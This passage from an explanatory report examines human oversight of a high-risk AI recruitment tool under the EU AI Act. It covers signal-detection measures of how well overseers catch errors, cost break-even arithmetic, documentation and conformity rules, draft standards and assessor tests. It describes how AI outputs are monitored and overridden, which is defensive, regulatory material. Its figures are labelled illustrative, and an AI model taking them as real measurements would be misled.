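*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists first used to study how people detect physical signals such as a tone, requires both the *hit rate*, here the share of wrong outputs that overseers override, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that they override. Suppose that in the employer's test the overseers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors and wrongly override 90 of 900 correct outputs. All figures from this test are illustrative. The hit rate is 70% (95% confidence interval about 60% to 78%),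 and the false-alarm rate is 10% (about 8% to 12%).

Accuracy would be misleading here. The overseers decided 880 of the 1,000 cases correctly, or 88%, but someone who confirmed every recommendation without reading anything would have scored 90%.

The theory assumes that each case gives an overseer some impression of how likely the output is to be wrong. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look suspicious too. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and correct outputs, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the amount of evidence an overseer requires before overriding. They are calculated as

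d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For these overseers, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 0.38. If d′ were zero, they could not tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. A positive c means that they lean towards leaving outputs alone.

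The formula can't be used if an overseer catches every error, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases, so 20 catches out of 20 would count as 97.5%.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to human oversight. They argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and they count unfair outputs as errors as well as inaccurate ones. They give examples of how the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity and *response bias*, the tendency that c measures.

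This distinction helps the employer choose a remedy. Overseers with a low d′ may need better information, more time or practice with the tool's typical mistakes. Overseers with a high d′ and a high c can recognise errors but hesitate to act, perhaps because every override requires a written reason. The distinction also matters when performance appears to improve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, points out that accuracy can change because an overseer has become better at telling errors from correct outputs or because it has become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also warns that the usual measures of accuracy and reliance do not reveal whether an interface has shifted people's threshold. An employer that compares two screen designs should therefore calculate d′ and c for both.

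Response bias played a large part in people's judgements in the experiments on pay rises. Participants were readier to suspect discrimination when a decision fitted their expectations about who suffers from it. Jakob and colleagues found that whether the decision denied or granted a rise had a large effect on response bias but only a small one on sensitivity. These participants were not recruiters checking an AI system, but overseers might also question some kinds of rejection more readily without being any better at recognising which are wrong. The employer can check this by calculating response bias and sensitivity separately for rejections and for recommendations to advance, and for different groups of applicants.

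### When imperfect overseers are worth having

If the tool is wrong in 5% of live cases, the higher of the two rates compared earlier, overseers who perform like this catch 35 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 cases and miss the other 15. They also wrongly override 95 correct outputs. Even if they correct every error they catch, the total number of errors rises from 50 to 110.

By that count, the employer would be better off without them. But a missed error may cost much more than a wrong override. Let M be the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a wrong override. Without overseers, the errors cost 50M. With overseers, they cost 15M + 95W. Leaving aside the overseers' pay, oversight is worthwhile if

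15M + 95W < 50M

or, rearranged,

M / W > 95 / 35 ≈ 2.7

For oversight to break even, a missed error therefore has to do at least 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong override. This ratio is uncertain because the test contained only 100 errors. It would be about 3.2 if the true hit rate were 60%, and about 2.4 if it were 78%. It also rises if overseers notice an error but replace it with another mistake. If they properly corrected only 28 of the 35 errors they caught, it would be 3.4.

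Whether recruitment passes this test depends on which recommendations the overseers review. If they review only rejections, a wrong override gives a weak applicant an interview, which might waste an hour or two. A missed error denies a strong applicant the chance of a job, and that seems far more than 2.7 times as bad. If they review only recommendations to advance, a wrong override rejects a strong applicant, while a missed error only gives a weak one an interview. The ratio of harms is then probably below 1, and the same overseers would do more harm than good. The employer should also be careful about who estimates these harms, since it pays for the wasted interviews but a wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant.

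The share of errors among the reviewed cases also matters. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, overseers reduce the total number of errors only if more than 12.5% of the recommendations they review are wrong. This is a strong argument for routing. In the earlier example, overseers caught 21 of the 30 errors among the 180 routed recommendations and introduced 15, so the break-even ratio was only 15/21, or about 0.7.

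The employer can also try to change the criterion, which is how much evidence overseers require before they override. In the table, only the criterion varies, and the overseers' sensitivity stays at 1.8. The last four columns show counts per 1,000 reviewed cases, of which 50 contain an error.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Wrong overrides | Total errors |
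|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 41 | 9 | 174 | 183 |
| 0.38 (as tested) | 70% | 10% | 35 | 15 | 95 | 110 |
| 1.0 | 46% | 3% | 23 | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| 1.6 | 24% | 0.6% | 12 | 38 | 6 | 44 |

Overseers who intervened only when they were nearly certain would reduce the total slightly, from 50 to 44, but they would miss three errors out of four. The best criterion depends on the costs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how to calculate it from the error rate, the sensitivity and the relative costs. In the notation used here,

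best c = ln[(1 − p)W / (pM)] / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. If a missed error costs three times as much as a wrong override, the best criterion is about 1.0. Counting each wrong override as one unit of cost, 1,000 cases then cost 108 units, compared with 140 at the criterion the overseers used in the test and 150 without any overseers. If a missed error costs ten times as much, the tested criterion is already about right.

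The employer can't simply tell an overseer to adopt a criterion (c) of 1.0, but it can give them a rule about how much evidence an override needs, show them their results, and test them again to see whether c has moved in the right direction.

### Limits of measurement

Overseers may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in a test because errors at work are rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They had become less willing to report a target, so both their hits and their false alarms fell. *XRIndex*, which describes a brief test for selecting screeners, takes earlier findings to mean that rarity affects the criterion (how readily people report a target) but not d′ (how well they distinguish images with a target from images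 without one).

If this also holds for recruitment, overseers would move down the table as errors became rarer. For illustration, overseers who caught 70% of errors in a test where 10% of recommendations were wrong might catch only 46% in live use, even though they could tell wrong recommendations from correct ones just as well. The employer can reduce this problem by running part of the test at the live error rate. But that would be too slow for an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases, so any test has to make the error artificially common and will probably overstate the catch rate. Threat projection partly addresses the same problem. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that it makes threats less rare for screeners and gives them regular feedback, which real threats seldom provide.

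People may also work differently when they know they are being tested. An overseer who usually skims applications may read every page for a week. The random audit of live decisions can reveal this. If, for example, overseers missed 15 of every 50 errors in the test but 25 of every 50 in the audit, the employer should trust the audit. Familiarity with the test items can also inflate the results. At the airport, the average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not determine whether screeners had become better at detecting threats or had learnt to recognise the stored images.

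The formulas for d′ and c also assume that overseers' impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Hofer found systematic departures from the expected pattern in X-ray screening data and recommends reporting a second measure of sensitivity, A′, alongside d′. An employer that wants to avoid such assumptions can still report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and can calculate the break-even ratio from those two and the error rate.

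Some decisions have no agreed right answer. The two recruiters who prepare the test will disagree about some applicants, and if the employer drops those cases, it measures performance only on the clear ones. Fairness poses a deeper problem. Langer and colleagues argue that testers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count an unfair output as detected or missed. In the later paper on compliance testing, Langer, Lazar and Baum add that the several definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. For example, a recommendation could be an error under a standard that requires the tool to advance equal shares of men and women, but correct under one that requires the same pass mark for everybody.

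The employer can test how well overseers apply its chosen standard, but this test cannot show whether the standard is right. For disputed cases, the employer can at least give the same applications to several overseers and record how often they agree. Frequent disagreement would mean that an applicant's chances depend on who reads the CV, but overseers who always agree may all be making the same mistake.

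## Documenting oversight and judging whether it works

The illustrative employer tested its overseers and found, among other things, that they caught 70 of 100 seeded errors. No article of the AI Act expressly requires it to record those results. The Act does require many other documents, mostly from the provider, and an outsider who wants to judge the oversight will usually start with them.

### What providers and deployers must write down

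Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. According to AESIA, the documentation is meant to give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs and of the technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. The software company might write in this assessment that its tool holds every rejection until an overseer confirms it, and explain how the screen presents a score.

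Annex IV also requires a description of the provider's testing, with signed and dated test reports. The description must cover the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" in the same section of the Act. Article 14 is in that section, so a provider that has measured how well people oversee its system should report the results. The documentation must also demonstrate that the system complies with Article 14, and a description of the on-screen interface cannot demonstrate that. A provider that has measured nothing could argue that it has no oversight metric to describe, but this requirement makes the argument weak.

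The instructions for use under Article 13 go to the deployer and must describe the oversight measures, the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. If the software company knows that its tool misjudges a third of applicants with career breaks (an illustrative figure), saying so would help overseers more than general advice to be vigilant.

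Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include written procedures for testing before, during and after development, and to state how often the provider runs the tests. The software company could use these procedures to require a new seeded-error test after every major update. A small provider may keep its quality system simpler, but the system must still provide the level of protection the Act requires.

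Deployers have much less to write. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe who may be affected, what harm those people risk, how it will implement human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A city council that recruits with the tool would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer would not. Even the council's assessment would mostly be a forecast, because the council must write it before anybody has overseen the tool in use.

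### Who checks the documents

For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, under a procedure called *internal control*. Nobody outside the company has to review the technical documentation before the system is first sold. The provider verifies that its quality system meets Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider then declares conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

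Some systems must be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. A provider of a biometric system covered by Annex III may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Products such as insulin pumps follow the procedure in their own safety legislation, which often involves a notified body too.

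Under Annex VII of the Act, notified bodies may demand further evidence or tests, and they must carry out adequate tests themselves if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. A recruitment tool could therefore reach the market with much less outside testing than a face recognition system, although both are high-risk.

The recitals justify this difference by citing existing product certifiers' limited experience with such systems, and restrict outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This is a fair practical reason, since a certifier used to checking machinery may not know how to judge whether a recruiter reads CVs properly. But internal control leaves the judgement to a company that wants to sell the product and whose engineers may sincerely believe that a clear screen is enough.

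### What authorities can test, and what a breach can cost

National *market surveillance authorities* supervise systems after release. They can demand the provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks were not enough. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance also lets them inspect premises without warning and acquire products under a cover identity. The AI Act extends these powers to deployers, so an inspector could visit the employer as well as the software company.

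If the documentation is not enough to establish whether discrimination has occurred, Article 77 also allows equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to ask the market surveillance authority to organise testing of the system "through technical means". For the recruitment tool, this might mean submitting pairs of fictitious CVs that are identical except for a career break in one.

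Such a test would show how the tool treats career breaks, but not whether the overseers would have corrected it. A power to test a system by technical means probably does not include a power to make two employees take a seeded-error test. An inspector could still ask for existing results, request a demonstration and watch the overseers work. If the authority then finds that the system presents a risk and does not comply, it must give the operator at most 15 working days to take corrective action or to withdraw or recall the system. An employer that needs eight more overseers would struggle to hire them in that time.

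Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports fines for breaches of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher figure for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises. For example, a company with a turnover of €800 million would risk a fine of up to €24 million, and a small software firm with a turnover of €20 million would risk up to €600,000. These limits apply to a provider whose system does not meet Article 14 and to a deployer that breaches Article 26. They do not cover breaches of Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an impact assessment depends on national law.

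The maximum fine for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This could matter for written commitments. Suppose an authority asks the employer how it oversees the tool, and the employer answers "a human reviews every decision" although its overseers open only 180 of 1,200 applications. That answer might itself be a breach, however good the 180 reviews are.

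### Where the standards stand

A technical standard could specify in more detail what evidence of oversight providers and assessors should expect. In December 2025, AESIA still listed logging, transparency and human oversight as the subjects of a single draft, prEN 18229-1. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, published in February 2026, the German engineering association VDE expected EN 18229-1 to turn the oversight duties into engineering measures.

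The plan then changed, and in March 2026 CEN had a separate project, prEN 18229-3, covering both transparency and human oversight. Transparency later moved to its own part, prEN 18229-2, leaving only human oversight in prEN 18229-3.

The logging part went to public enquiry first, on 28 May, and the enquiry was due to close on 27 July. During a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on a draft. The oversight part followed about two months later. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British catalogue entry for the draft, is dated 30 July. The German edition appeared on 7 August and was open for comment until 7 October. After an enquiry, the drafters still have to deal with the comments, and a draft at this stage has no legal effect under the Act.

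The draft's table of contents covers the practical problems of oversight more closely than Article 14 does. It lists clauses on the time available to react, on overload, and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It lists separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. It also includes conditions under which a provider may leave measures to the deployer, and limits on the risk that may remain when it does.

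The most interesting clause for documentation is "Testing for automation bias", which appears beside a clause on awareness of that bias. If the testing clause is kept after the comments are considered, a provider that follows the standard will need some kind of test evidence in addition to a warning and training material.

The quality management standard mentioned earlier is still the only one with legal effect under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It gives software companies a recognised way to organise their testing and record-keeping, but they cannot use it to claim conformity with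 Article 14.

Citation creates a *presumption of conformity*. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. The Commission reviews each published standard against the Act before citing it, and an annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement. The presumption extends only as far as that coverage, a limit repeated in the Commission's standardisation request. If the final standard covered the override button but not the overseers' ability to detect anomalies, the software company would still have to prove that ability by other means.

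The presumption gives the drafters considerable influence over what counts as enough evidence. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the range of experts on the responsible committee, JTC 21, and the complainant had asked the Commission for documents on their affiliations. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the organisations that develop these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Employers and applicants might reasonably want to know whether the people who decide how much testing is necessary work for companies that would have to pay for it, though this does not mean that the oversight draft is biased.

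### If the oversight standard is late

Article 14 will apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027 whether or not a standard on oversight exists. Without one, the software company has to describe in its technical documentation how it has met the requirement. Following the draft standard would be sensible, but an authority would not have to presume that the result complies.

Article 43 prescribes internal control for recruitment tools whether or not the standard is late, so the delay would not send them to a notified body. Providers of biometric systems, however, lose the option of internal control and have to use a notified body if no harmonised standard covers the relevant requirements and the Commission has adopted no substitute. A late standard could therefore mean more outside testing for these systems, and probably longer queues for it.

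The Commission may adopt *common specifications* in place of standards under Article 41 if, for instance, the standards bodies miss their deadline. These also create a presumption of conformity.

The timetable is tight. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, a secondary summary, CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, aiming to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. The quality management standard took legal effect about 11 weeks after its publication was announced. If the oversight standard appeared in July 2027 and the Commission took equally long, providers would have about two months to apply it before December. In that time they could compare an existing design with the standard, but not redesign a screen, test it with overseers and redesign it again.

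### AESIA's list of 32 documents

Until the standard is published, AESIA's guide is one of the more detailed official accounts of what an oversight file might contain. Its 32 items fall into five groups.

| Group | Number | What the documents are |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 16 | Eight statements of requirements from the deployer, and eight sets of manuals from the provider |
| Human-machine interface | 8 | User manuals from the provider |
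| Governance | 3 | A governance model from each party, and one for biometric identification |
| Forced error | 1 | Manuals that describe the function |
| Level of autonomy and interruption | 4 | The chosen level and its procedure, and manuals for using it and for stopping the system |

The 24 documents in the first two groups concern how the system and its interface support other articles of the Act, such as those on data, logging and cybersecurity. The remaining eight are more directly about oversight, but none of the 32 documents includes a record of errors caught.

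Oddly, the guide recommends forced-error tests, but its documentation list doesn't include their results. The list requires only a manual describing the forced-error mode. It also omits the business continuity plan that the guide mentions for restoring the service after a shutdown.

There is a good case for such lists, because a small software firm may lack the staff or money for a study with 1,000 cases but can still write a manual. The Act also lets small and medium-sized providers submit the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. AESIA's list is not mandatory.

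Documents also make decisions traceable. If a governance document names the manager who decided that two overseers were enough, an inspector knows whom to ask, and the manager may think harder before signing. Assessors need the documents to interpret test results, because they have to know what the overseers were supposed to do before judging whether they did it. Test results become outdated sooner than a division of responsibilities does, because the share of errors that overseers catch may change whenever the system is updated.

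The objection to the list is that a company could complete all 32 items before any overseer has used the system. Completing it may also take time that a small firm could have spent on a test. An employer that buys a finished recruitment tool did not specify the tool's data governance or cybersecurity, so writing eight statements of requirements after the purchase would teach the employer very little about its overseers.

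Proportionality is therefore a better argument for a small test than for no test. A firm with two overseers could seed 20 errors among 200 past applications and record on one page how many errors they caught, how many correct outputs they reversed, which software version they used and how long it took to stop the system. If the overseers split the 200 cases and spent four minutes on each, the test would take each of them just under seven hours (illustrative figures). It would give only a rough catch rate, but it would reveal an overseer who confirms everything. The page of results would be a useful addition to the existing 32 items.

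### Two tools for assessors and providers

The 2025 verification framework by Buscemi and colleagues has a related weakness in that none of its seven activities for human oversight is a test. Three of them check whether users can consent to the AI, set preferences or opt out, which has little to do with whether an overseer can protect a job applicant.

The framework is much more demanding about technical robustness and safety, where five of its seven activities are tests, than about human oversight. One of these tests is chaos engineering, in which engineers inject faults into a realistic environment to see whether the system copes. A seeded-error test does much the same with people, but the framework's section on oversight includes nothing like it. An assessor could also apply the existing oversight activities more strictly. For example, to "assess whether human operators are able to supervise"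 a system, the assessor could give them wrong outputs and count how many they catch. Buscemi and colleagues allow for such adaptations, since they describe their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) offers a recruitment toolkit that turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into guiding questions for providers. The researchers developed it with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their example is a system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, while recruiters make the final decision.

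The toolkit's questions are meant to make developers reflect while they can still change the design, and to help them collect evidence as they go. The framework is more useful to someone who later has to decide what to check, because it distinguishes evidence about procedures from evidence about behaviour. A question such as "Can the overseer override the score?" may prompt a developer to run a test, but the developer can also write an answer without running one. Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical and quantitative evaluation of their toolkit to future work, so nobody yet knows whether providers that answer the questions build systems that people oversee better.

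The toolkit paper identifies a problem that the framework's general tables do not show. A provider that builds on somebody else's model remains responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information needed to demonstrate it. The software company might never learn why the underlying model misreads foreign diplomas. This limits what it can write about the system's weaknesses, and so what overseers can know. The overseers can still be tested, because counting how many misread diplomas they catch requires only the outputs and the correct answers.

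### Two files for the same recruitment system

Suppose an assessor receives a file about the recruitment tool from each of two employers that use it. The files and their figures are invented for illustration.

The *policy file* contains the policy that a human reviews every decision, the provider's manual and two training certificates.

The *results file* contains the same kinds of document and four others:

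- a seeded-error test on the current software version, with the same results as the one described earlier, including 24 of 25 unreadable files caught but only 10 of 25 wrongful rejections after a career break
- records of 10,800 reviews over 60 working days, with 1,300 overrides, 39 of which came too late to stop the rejection email
- a history of five alarms, four of which somebody answered within an hour, while the fifth went off on a Friday evening and waited until Monday
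- a report on a rehearsed stop, in which six minutes passed between the alarm and the tool's last action, and 12 emails reached the dummy mailbox after somebody had pressed the button

The table sets out what the assessor can conclude about each ability in Article 14(4).

| Ability | From the policy file | From the results file | Live demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system and detect anomalies | Somebody explained the tool's limits to the overseers | They notice unreadable files but miss most errors about career breaks, and nobody covers alarms at weekends | Introduce an unfamiliar fault on a copy of the system and see whether an overseer reports it unprompted |
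| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | They have attended a course on it | They accepted 30 of 100 wrong recommendations, for whatever reason | Have them judge similar cases without the recommendation and compare the results |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains the score | They often act correctly on an output, which suggests but does not prove that they understand it | Show them a low score, a missing score and a low-confidence score, and ask what each means |
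| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system | They have permission on paper | They do override, and 97% of overrides take effect in time | Override a fictitious applicant's rejection just before the emails go out, and process another applicant without the tool |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | The manual describes a stop button | The button stops the tool, but not the emails already in the queue | Have whoever is on duty stop a copy without warning, then check the queue and the applications |

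The assessor can use the policy file to learn what the employer intended and to find contradictions, such as a promise to review every decision when there are only two overseers to do it.

The results file is much more informative, but some of its numbers could have more than one explanation. The overseers may have missed 15 of the 25 career-break errors because they trusted the tool, or because they judge applicants with career breaks badly even without it. The demonstration for point (b) would help show which. If the same people judged 22 of 25 comparable cases correctly without seeing the recommendation, it was probably misleading them, and the employer could hide it until they have decided. If they judged only 11 correctly, hiding it would make little difference, and they would need a clearer rule about career breaks.

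Figures can also make oversight look better than it is. The employer chose the test cases and may have chosen easy ones. If one of the two overseers has since left, much of the evidence concerns somebody who no longer does the job. An assessor should therefore ask who selected the cases, and compare the test with the random audit of live decisions. The assessor should also ask whether anyone later wrote to the 39 applicants whose overrides came late, since they received a rejection after a human had decided otherwise.

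The employer with the results file is more exposed to criticism. An authority could treat those 39 emails as evidence of a breach, while the policy file contains no failures because nobody looked for any. If authorities penalised employers for results files and accepted policy files, employers would soon learn not to test. The Act gives authorities some room to avoid this, because when they set a fine they must consider the operator's cooperation, how the breach came to light and what the operator did to reduce the harm. They could be more lenient about a fault that an employer found and repaired than about the same fault at a company that never checked, and they could ask any employer with a policy file to demonstrate its oversight.

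An assessor with only an hour should probably test the override just before the emails go out. The test needs one fictitious applicant and someone to watch the mailbox and the interview list. It shows within minutes whether the button works, whether the overseer may press it without asking a manager, and whether the decision still reaches the applicant in time. If the rejection arrives anyway, the assessor has found a failure that would not have to appear in any of AESIA's 32 documents.
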